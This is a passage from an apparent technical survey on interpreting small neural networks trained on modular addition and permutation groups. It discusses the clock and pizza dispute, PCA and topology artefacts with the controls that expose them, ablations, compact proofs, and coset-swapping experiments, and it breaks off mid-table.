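|---|---|---|---|
| Adding, uniform attention, learnable attention | Mostly (1,0,0) | (1,0,0) or (1,1,0) | (1,1,0), sometimes (1,0,0) |
| Concatenating | (1,2,1) | (1,1,0) | (1,1,0) |

The discs at the logits are probably annuli with undetected holes. The two attention designs gave nearly identical results, except that with learnable attention fewer discs persisted into later layers.

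If learnable attention added the angles by itself, the first hidden layer would have Betti numbers (1,1,0), so this result extends the finding from one published model to many networks. But (1,0,0) also fits a solid ball or a single point cluster, so it identifies a disc only together with PCA. Betti numbers also don't show which inputs lie where, so a circle ordered by a − b has the same Betti numbers as one ordered by a + b.

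### The same first layer, different computations

In the workshop abstract *The Geometry and Topology of Modular Addition Representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues argue that the clock and pizza circuits are geometrically equivalent and "thus equivalent representations". But circuits with equivalent representations can still use different algorithms, or even compute different functions.

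Consider a torus cluster with independent phases φL and φR, and outgoing weights cos(θk + φL + φR) for answer k. This cluster adds its inputs. If one changes the outgoing weights to cos(θk + φL − φR), its average contribution per neuron becomes

(4/3π²) · cos(θa − θb − θk),

so it now subtracts b from a. The preactivations haven't changed, so neither have their PCA plot, their Betti numbers or the phase alignment distribution.

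The disputed networks all add, so the question is whether they do so in the same way. Because some first-layer neurons in the learnable-attention networks include a wave in a + b, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that attention acts as a weak nonlinear layer. Even a weak nonlinearity can matter for inputs a disc handles badly. Suppose every neuron in a disc cluster has a wave in a + b with the right phase, and this wave accounts for 1% of the variance. Two principal components would still explain 99% of the variance. But for inputs 29 steps apart at frequency 1, each neuron's contribution to the correct answer would rise about sixfold, from 0.006 to 0.036. No one has reported whether this explains why Model B's accuracy didn't depend on a − b, but a plot of the disc couldn't rule it out.

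The older measures also still separate the two attention designs. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues computed gradient symmetricity for all 205,379 triples instead of a random 100. The distance between uniform and learnable attention is 0.775, which they describe as small but label a very strong difference in their own table. Distance irrelevance separates the designs less well. Individual networks from the two designs overlap on both measures, so neither can always identify a network's design.

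They argue that both measures only detect whether a neuron's two phases differ. The mathematics partly supports this. For simple neurons with independent, evenly spread phases, the cosine similarity of the gradients is again cos(θa − θb), which averages to zero, as it does for a clock. The correct logits are also equal on average. Both measures would therefore classify a concatenating network as a clock, although it has no attention and its preactivations contain no products of the inputs. Zhong and colleagues had seen very high distance irrelevance in such networks and left them for future work, and the torus now provides an explanation for those high values.

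Gradient symmetricity has further weaknesses as evidence about algorithms. A network with uniform attention mostly operates on the sum of the two embeddings, so its design alone pushes the value close to 1. The gradients also measure responses to small changes in the embeddings, which no real input produces, so two networks could give the same outputs for all 3,481 inputs and still differ on this measure. The value of 0.775 is good evidence that learnable attention changes how the network combines its inputs, but it doesn't show that the network multiplies them as the clock algorithm requires.

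Networks with and without attention also differ in their deeper layers. McCracken and colleagues replaced the preactivations of trained networks with fitted waves and checked whether accuracy stayed at 100%. In networks without attention, separate waves in a and b were enough in every layer. In transformers, they were enough only in the first layer, and later layers also needed waves in a + b. In *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues interpret the waves in a + b as the clock reappearing later in the network. On this view, transformers with either attention design start with pizza neurons and build clock-like features from them.

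Part of the disagreement is therefore about the level of description. In their earlier paper, McCracken and colleagues say that all these networks follow one abstract algorithm, the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem, but that their features can be "computed by very different pizza or clock circuits". This is compatible with Zhong and colleagues' findings. The stronger claim of December 2025, that the circuits are the same, needs evidence from the ReLU and the outgoing weights as well as from the first-layer shape.

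### Is the shared map a finding?

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also base their case for universality, the idea that similar networks learn similar solutions, on the torus-to-circle map that they think all four designs approximate. This map is the clock's angle-addition formula with the coordinates renamed, so finding that a network approximates it is not evidence against the clock. Any network that places its inputs on circles, places its answers on a circle and adds correctly must send the angles θa and θb to a point near θa + θb, however it computes the sum.

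A similar problem affects the claim, made in the Fields Institute talk abstract *Interpretation and Geometry of Representations of Group Operations in Neural Networks*, that every network learns either one universal shape or a linear projection of it. For simple neurons, this claim holds whatever the phases and amplitudes are, because every such preactivation is a linear function of the same four coordinates. It would hold even for a cluster that ignored b, whose points would form a circle ordered by a.

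*Beyond Neural Collapse* reports that networks trained on modular addition compress both their embeddings and their output weights to circles in two dimensions. The task doesn't require circles, since a network could also answer correctly by arranging the answers as equidistant points. A theory called neural collapse predicts that arrangement for a classifier with equally common classes, and it takes 58 dimensions for 59 answers.

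It is less clear how universal the circles are. Zhong and colleagues counted a network as circular if the first four principal components of its embeddings were almost pure waves. Only 34% of their one-layer transformers qualified, and between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers. They excluded the rest from their comparison of clocks and pizzas. These percentages may be too low, because PCA mixes frequencies of equal strength, so a network with several perfect circles can fail the test. But Zhong and colleagues also found embeddings whose first component formed a line, which this mixing may not explain.

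A rule about phases is a better candidate for a shared algorithm. In networks trained on complete addition tables, He and colleagues found that each neuron's output phase was close to the sum of its two input phases. The rule covers both shapes. When the two input phases are equal, their sum is twice the input phase, which is the relation Yip and colleagues found in a transformer with uniform attention. Measurements of the weights could have contradicted the rule, and it excludes the subtracting cluster described above. Neither team tested it on learnable attention, the design at the centre of the dispute.

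### How similar is similar enough?

Even two networks that run the same algorithm don't have identical activations, so any claim of equivalence needs a baseline. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) compared the first-layer activations of networks for addition modulo 31 using centred kernel alignment, a similarity score between 0 and 1. Networks that differed only in their random seed scored 0.57. Different frequencies could account for much of the shortfall from 1, since two networks with equally strong preactivation discs that share half of their frequencies would score about 0.5. The universality claim therefore applies to neuron clusters after remapping, not to whole layers.

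In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) propose a way to set such a baseline. They wrote six algorithms for checking whether a list of ten numbers is a permutation, built a transformer for each and generated 100 variants of each transformer. They then measured whether similarity of activations could separate the variants of one algorithm from those of another, with a score of 1 meaning that it could not. Variants of the same algorithm scored high. Different algorithms that sort the list averaged 0.43 when compared with one another and 0.01 when compared with algorithms that look for duplicates.

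For modular addition, one could build clock, pizza and torus networks by hand, vary them in the same way and see which the trained networks resemble. The intermediate score for the sorting algorithms suggests that two algorithms can be partly equivalent. This might be true of clocks and pizzas, since they share circular embeddings and output weights.

Even this wouldn't guarantee a unique answer. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) tested standard criteria for mechanistic explanations on small networks and found that more than one explanation satisfied them at every stage. *Representation biases* (2025) reviews cases in which a system's representations don't match its computations.

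Zhong and colleagues don't appear to have published a reply, and later papers haven't settled on one account. In June 2026, Nguyen cited the clock and the pizza as two algorithms for the same task, and the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem as unifying them. In October, *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* still described the standard transformer as running the clock algorithm.

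## How the plots mislead, and the controls that expose it

In the clock and pizza dispute, both sides accept the plots and disagree about what follows from them. But a plot can itself be wrong, either by showing a shape the network didn't learn or by hiding one it did. Most of these errors leave a recognisable sign, and the controls are usually easy to run.

### Waves and arches from smooth data

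PCA produces waves from almost any smooth data. The coordinates it gives to n inputs are the eigenvectors of an n × n matrix K, where K(x,y) measures how similar the centred activations for x and y are. Suppose the inputs lie on a ring and K depends only on the distance between them, so K(x,y) = k(x − y) with k(z) = k(−z). Substituting y = x − z and expanding the cosine gives

Σ_y k(x − y)·cos(2πfy/n) = λ_f·cos(2πfx/n), where λ_f = Σ_z k(z)·cos(2πfz/n).

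The sine terms cancel because k is symmetric. The same calculation gives sin(2πfx/n) the same eigenvalue, so plotting the two components against each other gives a circle whatever k is. If neighbouring inputs have similar activations, λ_f is usually largest at frequency 1. *Physical meaning of principal component analysis for classical lattice systems with translational invariance* (Park, 2024) reaches the same conclusion for physical systems that look the same after any shift.

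When the underlying points lie along a line instead of a ring, the plot shows an arch instead of a circle. *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods* (Diaconis, Goel and Holmes, 2008) analyzed 401 members of the 2005 US House of Representatives. It measured the distance between two members by how often they disagreed over 669 roll-call votes, and compressed the large distances, which are less reliable. Multidimensional scaling, a relative of PCA that starts from distances, then produced two horseshoes, one for each party.

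They proved that evenly spaced points on a line produce such a horseshoe. For a point at position t between 0 and 1, the first coordinate is close to a multiple of sin(3.67(t − ½)) and the second to a multiple of cos(6.39(t − ½)), up to a constant. The order of the members along the horseshoes was real and broadly matched independent ratings of how liberal they were. The bend was not a second political dimension. If the method had been given exact distances along a line, it would have drawn a straight line.

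Neuroscientists have met the same problem. *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (Shinn, 2023) showed that PCA can produce oscillations from signals that are merely smooth, or that are shifted copies of one another. A commentary on that paper, *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (Dyer and Kording, 2023), adds that datasets as different as a single Gaussian cloud, a mixture of several Gaussians, and the outline of a dinosaur can have identical principal components.

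The neurons in a cluster are often shifted copies of one another, and PCA can turn shifted copies of other shapes into sinusoids. In a blog demonstration, Konstantin (2012) made 1,000 randomly shifted copies of one random step-shaped vector, and PCA returned sine and cosine waves. Suppose that each neuron in a network for addition modulo 59 were on for a run of 29 neighbouring elements and off for the rest, with the runs starting at random places. The first two components would still show a clean circle, although no neuron computes a cosine. They would hold only 81% of the variance, with most of the rest at higher frequencies. Unlike the circle, the variance shares and the individual neurons' activations distinguish this network from one whose neurons compute cosines.

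An arch can also appear in plots of training over time. *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein, 2018) proves that a long random walk in very many dimensions has about 61% of its variance in the first principal component and 15% in the second. The walk's coordinate on component k is proportional to cos(πkt/T), where t is the step and T is the length of the walk, so the first two components trace a parabola that turns halfway through. In a plot of a network's weights at successive checkpoints, an analyst could mistake this turn for the moment of grokking. Repeating the PCA on the first half of the run exposes the error, because the turn of a random walk moves to the new midpoint.

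Smoothness doesn't explain the circles in most group-operation networks. One-hot inputs have no built-in order, so before training all pairs of elements are equally similar on average, and no frequency stands out. Smoothness in integer order would also tend to produce frequency 1, but the clusters that Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues plotted all had much higher frequencies.

Still, the waves are weak evidence. With one-hot inputs and the complete addition table, no element is special, so K(x,y) averaged over random seeds can depend only on x − y. Pooling neurons from many networks would therefore produce waves regardless of what the networks had learned. This symmetry does not explain why a single network concentrates on a few frequencies.

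### Networks that have not learned the operation

Three comparison networks can show whether a shape comes from learning the group operation.

One control is to run the whole analysis, including the sorting of neurons, on the same network before training. Sorting puts some structure into any data. In an adding network for n = 59 with random weights, the strongest of a neuron's 29 frequencies holds about 14% of its variance on average, because it is the largest of 29 random numbers. A cluster of such neurons therefore shares a frequency before the network has learned anything. In the trained discs, two components held over 99% of the variance, and that share should be compared with this baseline.

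One control is a network that has only memorised its training data. This is easy to get from a run that groks, because the network memorises before it generalises. Nguyen's multiplication network, for example, spent thousands of epochs in this state. An early checkpoint from this period is safer than a late one, because the structure that later generalises may start to form before test accuracy rises.

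**A network trained on shuffled labels.** Every training pair gets a random answer, so the network can only memorize the answers. The experimenter has to shuffle the individual entries of the operation table. Renaming the answers consistently, so that every 5 becomes 31, for example, leaves the group intact, and a network with one-hot outputs can learn it just as before. If the network adds embeddings from a shared table, (a,b) and (b,a) also need the same random answer, because both pairs give the same sum.

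If a shape appears in all three controls, it comes from the architecture, the inputs or the analysis. If it appears in the memorising networks but not in the untrained one, it depends on training but not on the group operation.

### Shapes that don't fit in two dimensions

As earlier examples showed, a plot of two components can make a torus look like a filled disc, or make six equidistant points appear to cluster. The warning sign is that the two components explain a low share of the variance, 50% for the torus and 40% for the six points. The remedy is to print every component's variance share beside the plot and to plot every pair of important components, which takes six plots for the torus and ten for the six points.

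Course notes from SOCR, a statistics resource at the University of Michigan, list standard ways to decide how many components to keep. Parallel analysis compares each eigenvalue with the corresponding one from random data. The broken-stick rule compares each component's share of the variance with the average length of the corresponding piece of a stick broken at random, ordered from longest to shortest. For 100 neurons, the longest piece averages 5.2% of the stick and the fourth longest 3.4%. A torus has four components with about 25% of the variance each and almost none in the rest, so the rule keeps four.

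These rules don't protect against the smoothness artefact. If an analyst creates the random data for parallel analysis by shuffling each column separately, the shuffling also destroys the smoothness. The top components of a random walk then explain much more variance than those of its shuffled copy, and the analyst wrongly concludes that the arch is real. A control has to keep the property that might be causing the pattern, which here is smoothness.

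One can test a disc by arranging each neuron's preactivations in a grid over a and b, then shifting each grid, with wraparound, by independent random amounts along a and b. This preserves each neuron's waves and removes only the relation between its two phases. If aligned phases produced the disc, it becomes a torus, and instead of two principal components that each explain about 50% of the variance, there are four that each explain about 25%.

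When eigenvalues are tied, even a complete set of plots shows just one arbitrary choice of axes. Regressing cosθa on all the components with appreciable variance avoids this problem. Here θa is the angle of input a at the cluster's frequency. The R² is 1 for a torus and ½ for a disc, regardless of how PCA rotates the axes.

### Holes that persistent homology misses or misreads

Persistent homology increases a distance ε from zero, joining every two points that are closer than ε and filling in each triangle once all three of its sides are present. Each loop appears at one value of ε and disappears at a larger one, when triangles have filled it. Analysts usually treat loops that survive over a wide range of ε as real and the others as noise.

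This is why the method can indicate a disc when the logits form an annulus with a small hole. If the ideal annulus for n = 59 is scaled to an outer radius of 1, its innermost ring of points has a radius of 0.027 and the next ring 0.080.

| Loop | Appears at ε | Disappears at ε | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round the real hole | 0.003 | 0.047 | 0.044 |
| Round the gap between the two innermost rings | 0.008 | 0.053 | 0.045 |
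| Round a circle of radius 1, for comparison | 0.106 | 1.75 | 1.64 |

The gap between the rings exists only because there are finitely many inputs, but its loop persists over a slightly longer range than the loop around the real hole. Any cutoff on that range that keeps the hole therefore also keeps the gap.

The best control is an artificial annulus with the same number of points, a hole of the predicted size and a realistic amount of noise. If the software identifies this annulus as a disc, then getting a disc for the real logits is not evidence that they lack a hole. Analysts should also vary the settings. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues give a single nearest-neighbour setting, 250, for clouds of 3,481 points.

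Correct Betti numbers can also fail to identify the shape. A torus has one piece, two loops and one cavity, but so does a sphere with two circles attached at a single point. *Doughnut or Mickey Mouse?* (Ivshina, Anikeeva and Zhou, 2025) provides software that can distinguish them. It uses the cup product, an operation that combines two loops and gives a nonzero result only if they jointly span a surface. The two loops of a torus span its whole surface, but the two circles don't span the sphere, so their product is zero. The cup-length, which is the largest number of such features with a nonzero product, is 2 for the torus and 1 for the sphere with circles.

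The software gave the right answer for sample points from both shapes. On 2,000 points from a torus with radii 5 and 2, it succeeded in every trial when the noise had a standard deviation of up to 0.2. At 0.3, it succeeded in 80% of trials when it used 250 of the points as landmarks to save computation, but in none when it used 150.

Ivshina and colleagues then applied the test to recordings of grid cells, neurons that track an animal's position. An earlier study had counted loops and cavities and judged 24 of 27 recordings consistent with a torus. The new test confirmed 17. In two of the other ten, the loops and cavity expected of a torus were present, but the cavity appeared only after the longest-lived loop had disappeared, so that loop and the cavity could not belong to the same torus. The remaining eight had noisy data or perhaps too few cells. A negative result is therefore weak evidence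 against a torus. A positive result is not conclusive either, because a doughnut with two holes also passes the test.

The formula for simple neurons predicts that first-layer preactivations in modular addition form a torus, and the regression above can check this directly, so the circles and sphere are hardly a serious alternative there. The test is more useful where no formula exists.

In deeper layers, the more important ambiguity is between a circle and a Möbius band, which both have Betti numbers (1,1,0). A Möbius band is the shape formed by all unordered pairs of points on a circle, so a layer that still stores both inputs but not their order could have the same Betti numbers as a layer that has already computed the sum. Cup-length is 1 for both shapes, so it can't distinguish them either. The analyst can instead check whether input pairs with the same sum have similar activations.

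### Structure that comes with the input

If each number x is encoded as the point (cos(2πx/59), sin(2πx/59)) instead of a one-hot vector, the preactivations of a concatenating network with random weights form a torus before any training, with four principal components that each explain about 25% of the variance. Those of an adding network form a disc. Both pass every shape test described so far, and only the untrained control shows that the shape came from the input encoding.

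One-hot inputs rule out this error but allow a subtler one, which Kvinge and colleagues accounted for when they tested for subgroups. They used linear classifiers, or probes, to predict whether both inputs belonged to a subgroup H, such as the subgroups of order 20 and 50 in C₁₀₀, the rotations in D₃₀ and D₅₀, or the even permutations in S₅.

If the two inputs are concatenated one-hot vectors, a probe can tell whether both belong to a subgroup H from the input alone. It gives weight 1 to every member of H in each half and answers yes when the total exceeds 1.5. This works for any set of elements, so a successful probe on an early layer doesn't show that the network has learned anything about subgroups. In the transformer experiments, the probe read the position of the "=" symbol, whose input is always the same, so it could succeed only after attention had moved information about the two inputs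 to that position.

Kvinge and colleagues therefore trained a second probe on a random set of elements of the same size as H. Probes generally did substantially better on subgroups than on random sets, especially in later layers, where less of the original encoding remains. The results varied from run to run, and probes performed close to chance on some networks that multiplied accurately. In transformers trained on S₅, whether probes could detect the even permutations seemed related to how long the network took to converge. They could when it took more than 100 epochs, but not when it converged within 20 to 50.

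The random set is a good control for the input encoding, but it doesn't show that a network uses subgroups. Membership of the even permutations depends only on the sign irrep, while membership of a random set of 60 permutations depends on many irreps. A probe will therefore predict subgroup membership more accurately in any network that keeps the sign irrep and drops some of the others. Probing from the network's main irreps alone, as in the dihedral and dicyclic experiment, is a stricter control.

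Raw accuracy also needs a baseline. When H is half the group, only a quarter of all pairs have both elements in H, so a probe that always predicts "no" is right 75% of the time unless the experimenter balances the two classes. Without balancing, the same probe is right 96% of the time for the subgroup of order 20 in C₁₀₀.

Kvinge and colleagues' test for commutativity shows why trained networks should be compared with an untrained one. They measured how often a network gave the same answer to (a,b) and (b,a), right or wrong. Networks scored high in the first few epochs because they gave nearly every pair the same wrong answer. A lookup table with every answer correct would also score 100%, so a high score doesn't show that a network has learned commutativity. They therefore compared swapped pairs with other pairs that have the same answer. In five transformers trained on C₁₀₀, agreement on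 swapped pairs fell less and recovered sooner, which is modest evidence that the networks treated them differently. The difference may come partly from the architecture, since a transformer uses the same embedding table for both inputs.

### Scoring a colouring

The eye is a poor judge of how surprising an orderly colouring is, especially after a search through many colours. A score is more reliable. The simplest is the share of variance that the colour explains:

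(variance of the colour averages, weighted by class size) / (total variance of the points).

A random partition of N points into k classes explains, on average, (k − 1)/(N − 1) of the variance. In a lookup table for S₅, which has 120 points, six random classes of 20 explain about 4% of the variance, while 60 random classes of two explain about 50%. A score of 50% is therefore far above chance for the cosets of a subgroup of order 20, but no better than chance for those of a subgroup of order 2. A useful control is to score many random partitions with the same class sizes, which shows how far chance scores stray from the average.

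Most of the 156 subgroups of S₅ have different left and right cosets, so a search over coset partitions has roughly 300 to try. The best of 300 random partitions can also look good, so the fair baseline is the best result of an equally long search through random partitions with the same class sizes.

The score also has to match the claim. Colouring by a + b gives very different results on the shapes for modular addition:

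| Points | Variance explained by a + b |
|---|---|
| Preactivation disc | 0% |
| Random partition of the 3,481 pairs into 59 equal classes | 1.7% on average |
| Annulus of output contributions | 81% |
| Circle of output contributions | 100% |

The disc scores zero, although its spokes look perfectly ordered, because every spoke is centred on the origin. The score is correct as a measure of whether a linear layer could read off the sum, but it doesn't show whether the points are arranged by sum. That can be tested by measuring how often a point's nearest neighbours have a similar colour.

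Beating random partitions doesn't establish a particular explanation either. Six arcs of neighbouring elements on the circle for addition modulo 59 explain about 91% of the variance, compared with 9% for random classes. Yet 59 is prime, so none of the arcs is a coset. Any partition that follows a smooth shape will beat a random one. A claim about cosets is better tested against equally regular partitions, such as left cosets in place of right cosets (or the reverse), or the cosets of a different subgroup of the same order.

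Choosing the axes to separate the colours makes the problem worse. The embeddings in the S₅ networks of Chughtai and colleagues have more coordinates than there are permutations. With random embeddings of that size, a linear classifier can separate the permutations perfectly under any labelling, so only its accuracy on permutations left out of the fitting is evidence of structure. *The purposeful drunkard*, a LessWrong post, recommends roughly counting degrees of freedom in this way before believing any attractive PCA plot.

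### A checklist

1. Write down how the inputs enter the network, and whether that encoding already contains an order or a circle.
2. Run the full analysis on the untrained network, on an early checkpoint that has only memorised, and on a network trained on shuffled labels.
3. Print the variance shares beside every plot, and plot all pairs of the important components. If shares are tied, rely on distances or regressions.
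4. Look at single neurons to see whether they have the form that the plot suggests.
5. Try topological software on an artificial shape with the same number of points, noise and expected hole size.
6. Fix the list of colours in advance, and compare the best score with the best from an equal number of random partitions.
7. Repeat the analysis on several seeds and count the failures.
8. Change the network to find out whether it uses the structure, since none of the other steps can show that.

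## Testing an interpretation by changing the network

A plot of neurons' values does not show how the rest of the network uses them. Suppose one adds 20 neurons to a network for addition modulo 59, gives them perfect torus preactivations at a new frequency, and sets their outgoing weights to zero. PCA of these neurons shows a torus, but deleting all 20 does not change any of the network's answers. The same problem occurs to a lesser degree in trained networks. For example, Chughtai and colleagues could remove a large share of the variance without changing the loss.

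To find out whether a network uses a structure, one has to change the network and compare the effect with what the interpretation predicts. A drop in accuracy alone is not enough evidence that it does, because most changes to a trained network lower its accuracy.

### Replacing neurons with their formulas

One of the mildest tests replaces each neuron's preactivations with values from a fitted formula. If accuracy doesn't drop, it doesn't depend on whatever the formula leaves out. For n = 59, the preactivations of a first-layer neuron depend on 118 stored numbers, 59 for each input. A formula made of two waves has only five parameters: a shared frequency, two amplitudes and two phases.

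McCracken and colleagues ran this test on networks without attention that had one to four hidden layers of 1,024 neurons. They varied the learning rate and the weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and trained ten networks for each combination. A combination passed only if all ten networks kept 100% accuracy. A large share of the combinations passed even with every neuron in every layer replaced. In transformers, as described earlier, layers after the first also needed waves in a + b.

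This is good evidence that the formulas capture what matters in each neuron's preactivations. The test is less demanding in deeper layers, where the formula could include a wave at every frequency found in the first layer. Accuracy also depends only on which answer has the highest logit, so the margins could shrink without changing the accuracy. Because the researchers fitted each neuron separately, the test provides little evidence about how neurons work together. Researchers would expect it to succeed whether they describe the neurons by approximate cosets or by sinusoids.

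### Removing neurons

Ablation tests whether a network needs one of its parts by removing that part. Chughtai and colleagues relied on ablation in 2023. According to Stander and colleagues, those ablations showed that the irrep circuit was responsible for most of the network's performance.

Stander and colleagues then ran their own ablations on 128 networks trained on S₅, removing the neurons that were least constant on cosets. They first removed every neuron with a coset score of 1 or more. Accuracy didn't change in 126 networks and fell to 99% and 98% in the other two. This is weak evidence, because fewer than 1% of neurons, about one per network, scored that high. Lowering the threshold to 0.00001 removed 24 of the 128 neurons in the median network, and at least three quarters of the networks still had 100% accuracy. At a threshold of 0.0000001, the median network lost 42 neurons and accuracy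 collapsed in many networks, although the median accuracy was still 100%.

These results show that the networks can work without their less coset-like neurons. One would need to compare these ablations with removing 24 or 42 neurons at random to show that the coset score identifies the important ones. The ablations also can't distinguish the coset account from the irrep account, since nearly every neuron fits both.

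McCracken and colleagues removed neurons cluster by cluster from a network for addition modulo 91. Two of the clusters had only four neurons each, which combined several frequencies, and deleting either cluster barely affected accuracy. One of them was the cluster described earlier that combined multiples of 7 and responded only to remainders modulo 13, so the network's clearest example of exact cosets was almost unnecessary for its accuracy.

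Accuracy is a poor measure of an ablation's effect. A single frequency can be enough to give the correct answer the highest score, so deleting the clusters for all other frequencies could leave accuracy at 100%. The loss would still rise because the correct answer's margin over the others would shrink, so ablation studies should report both accuracy and loss.

The effect of removing a cluster also depends on whether its activations are replaced with zero or with their averages. In the sign circuit described earlier, the two neurons contribute 0 to the logit for answer c when the product is even and −2s(c) when it is odd, and the bias adds s(c). Setting both neurons to zero leaves the bias in place, so the circuit favours even permutations for every input, which causes part of the rise in loss. Replacing the neurons' activations with their averages avoids this. Half of all products are odd,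 so the average contribution is −s(c), which cancels the bias.

### Changing the nonlinearity

Stander and colleagues also changed the network to test specific properties of the coset circuit. The ReLU limits that circuit because it turns negative preactivations into zero, the value that should mark a particular coset of the product. Replacing the ReLU with the absolute value, which makes negative preactivations positive, should therefore lower the loss, and it did, from 1.97 × 10⁻⁶ to 3.69 × 10⁻¹³ on average over 128 networks. Stander and colleagues pointed out that the irrep algorithm doesn't predict this.

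Wu and colleagues repeated these experiments on 128 networks for addition modulo 53. Since 53 is prime, no coset circuit can explain these networks, yet every change had a similar effect.

| Change | S₅: accuracy | S₅: loss | Modulo 53: accuracy | Modulo 53: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 1.97 × 10⁻⁶ | 99.55% | 0.0711 |
| Swap the left and right embeddings | 1% | 4.76 | 3.85% | 4.15 |
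| Reverse the sign of the left embedding | 0% | 22.39 | 0% | 17.2 |
| Reverse both signs | 100% | 1.97 × 10⁻⁶ | 99.69% | 0.0663 |
| Replace the ReLU with the absolute value | 100% | 3.69 × 10⁻¹³ | 99.88% | 0.0045 |
| Add noise with mean 1 | 88% | 0.029 | 49.80% | 1.79 |
| Add noise with mean −1 | 98% | 0.0021 | 83.17% | 0.780 |

Wu and colleagues explain the effect of the absolute value by writing ReLU(x) as x/2 + |x|/2. In a ρ-set circuit, the x/2 parts of all the neurons add up to zero, so only |x|/2 affects the output, and replacing ReLU(x) with |x| doubles that output. When a network is already confident, its loss is roughly a sum of terms e^(−margin), so doubling the margins roughly squares the loss. Squaring the two original losses gives 3.9 × 10⁻¹² and 0.0051. The second is close to the measured 0.0045. The first is within about a factor of ten of the measured loss, which was less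 than one five-millionth of the original.

Waves also explain the effect of reversing signs modulo 53. Reversing a cosine shifts its phase by half a turn. Reversing both inputs changes the sum of a neuron's two phases by a full turn, so the output phase still matches. Reversing only one changes the sum by half a turn, which makes the cluster's contribution proportional to −cos(θa + θb − θk). The correct answer then gets the lowest score instead of the highest, so accuracy drops to 0%, below the 2% expected from guessing.

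The test result is therefore consistent with the coset account, but also with other accounts. It counts against the original irrep algorithm, mainly because that version did not specify the role of the ReLU and so gave no prediction about replacing it.

### Turning an explanation into a guarantee

A good explanation of a network should make the network's accuracy easier to check. Wu and colleagues used this idea to score explanations, following earlier work by Jason Gross and others. They wrote a program that takes a trained network and an interpretation of it, and returns an accuracy that the network is certain to reach. The calculation is called a compact proof if it is cheaper than trying every input. It works as follows:

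1. Build an idealised network that follows the interpretation exactly.
2. For each input pair, find the margin by which the idealised network prefers the correct answer.
3. Use the differences between the two networks to calculate the most that their logits could differ in a way that hurts the correct answer.
4. Count the input pairs for which the margin is larger than this difference.

The trained network must answer all of these pairs correctly, so their share of all pairs is a lower bound on its accuracy. A false interpretation can't inflate the bound, because the idealised network it produces either answers badly or differs too much from the trained one, and either problem lowers the bound towards zero.

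Trying every input takes on the order of mn³ steps for m neurons and n group elements, or about 221 million for S₅ with 128 neurons. The ρ-set interpretation reduces this to the order of mn², or about 1.8 million. One reason is that an ideal ρ-set circuit has the same margin for every input pair, so step 2 needs only one pair. The proof took 0.75 seconds on average and the full check 2.20 seconds, a smaller difference than the step counts suggest because the steps don't all take the same time. The speedup has no practical value for a group this small, but it measures how much the explanation has compressed the network.

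The ρ-set proof guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of the 100 networks that Wu and colleagues trained on S₅. Nearly every bound was close to either 100% or 0%, and the average was 50.4%. The average was 91.7% for the 55 networks without either of the known departures from the ρ-set account. Since 0.55 × 91.7 is 50.4, the proof guaranteed essentially nothing about the 45 networks with departures. These failures led the researchers to look for the departures.

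Wu and colleagues also wrote a proof based on the coset account, and it gave a bound of 0% for every network. The coset account specifies which inputs give a neuron the same value but not what those values are, so the program had to assume the worst case for everything else. Wu and colleagues caution that a low bound is not strong evidence against an explanation, because someone might find a better way to turn the explanation into a proof. A high bound is much more informative, and it covers all the neurons working together, unlike the fitted formulas and the ablations. It still doesn't rule out a different description of the same weights that works equally well.

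### Moving a coset from one sequence to another

A more direct test is to change the structure itself and predict the network's new answer, not just whether accuracy rises or falls. Zhang and Li did this in September 2026 with networks that track a running product. Each network reads a sequence of 100 random group elements and, after each one, must output the product of all the elements so far.

They trained three LSTMs and three GRUs, two standard types of recurrent network, on A₅, the group of 60 even permutations of five objects. Recurrent networks read one element at a time and carry a list of numbers, called the state, from each step to the next. Each had two layers and about 3.2 million weights.

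Partway through training, all six networks went through a stage in which about a third of their answers were correct. On average, 97% of the wrong answers were in the same right coset as the correct answer, for a subgroup C₃ whose three elements leave two of the objects in place. Because Zhang and Li multiply permutations from left to right, all the permutations in a right coset send those two objects to the same positions. There are 5·4 = 20 such cosets, each containing three permutations. The networks could therefore place those two objects correctly but could not reliably arrange the other three.

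Zhang and Li found this subgroup by comparing the errors with all 59 subgroups of A₅, and no other subgroup matched nearly as well. They also checked whether the errors follow left or right cosets. If they follow right cosets, only 10% of the errors should appear to stay within the subgroup when one compares the elements in the opposite order. The measured figure was 9.8%.

**Finding the coset in the state.** For each network, Zhang and Li saved three versions from this stage and ran each on 4,096 new sequences. They used 3,072 sequences to average one layer's states over each of the 20 cosets, then looked for the directions that best separated the averages. Three directions were enough in all three GRUs and one LSTM, while the other two LSTMs needed seven.

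In the four networks that needed three directions, the 20 averages lay close to the corners of a regular dodecahedron. Zhang and Li confirmed this from the angles between all pairs of points. The orbit rule from the section on non-commutative groups explains the shape. Every nontrivial irrep of A₅ has at least three dimensions. In a three-dimensional irrep, C₃ fixes a single axis, and the group moves a point on that axis to 60/3 = 20 places, which are the corners of a dodecahedron.

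Each input should then rotate the dodecahedron onto itself. Rotations fitted to the 60 possible inputs, in three or seven dimensions as needed, predicted the next coset averages with a relative squared error of at most 0.0023. As a control, Zhang and Li fitted rotations to 200 random rearrangements of the points, and the error was never below 0.649. The rotations describe the averages much better than single states. At each step, a state's deviation from its coset average shrank to between 36% and 60% of its previous size, whereas a pure rotation would not have changed its size.

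**Swapping the coset.** Zhang and Li took pairs of sequences from the 1,024 that they had held back, choosing pairs whose products were in different cosets at position 50. One sequence was the donor and the other the recipient. At position 50, they replaced part of the recipient's state s_r with the same part of the donor's state s_d:

s_r′ = s_r + (s_d − s_r)P,

where P keeps only the three or seven coset directions. The same trained network then continued with the recipient's remaining 50 inputs. If it uses these directions to store the coset, its later answers should be in the donor's coset, updated by the recipient's inputs.

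They tested 2,000 pairs for each saved version. The table gives the results for the middle version of each network. The last three columns show how often the later answers followed the coset the interpretation predicts.

| Network | Coset directions | Correct coset without any change | Swap the coset directions: follows donor | Swap everything else: follows recipient | Swap the whole layer: follows donor |
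|---|---|---|---|---|---|
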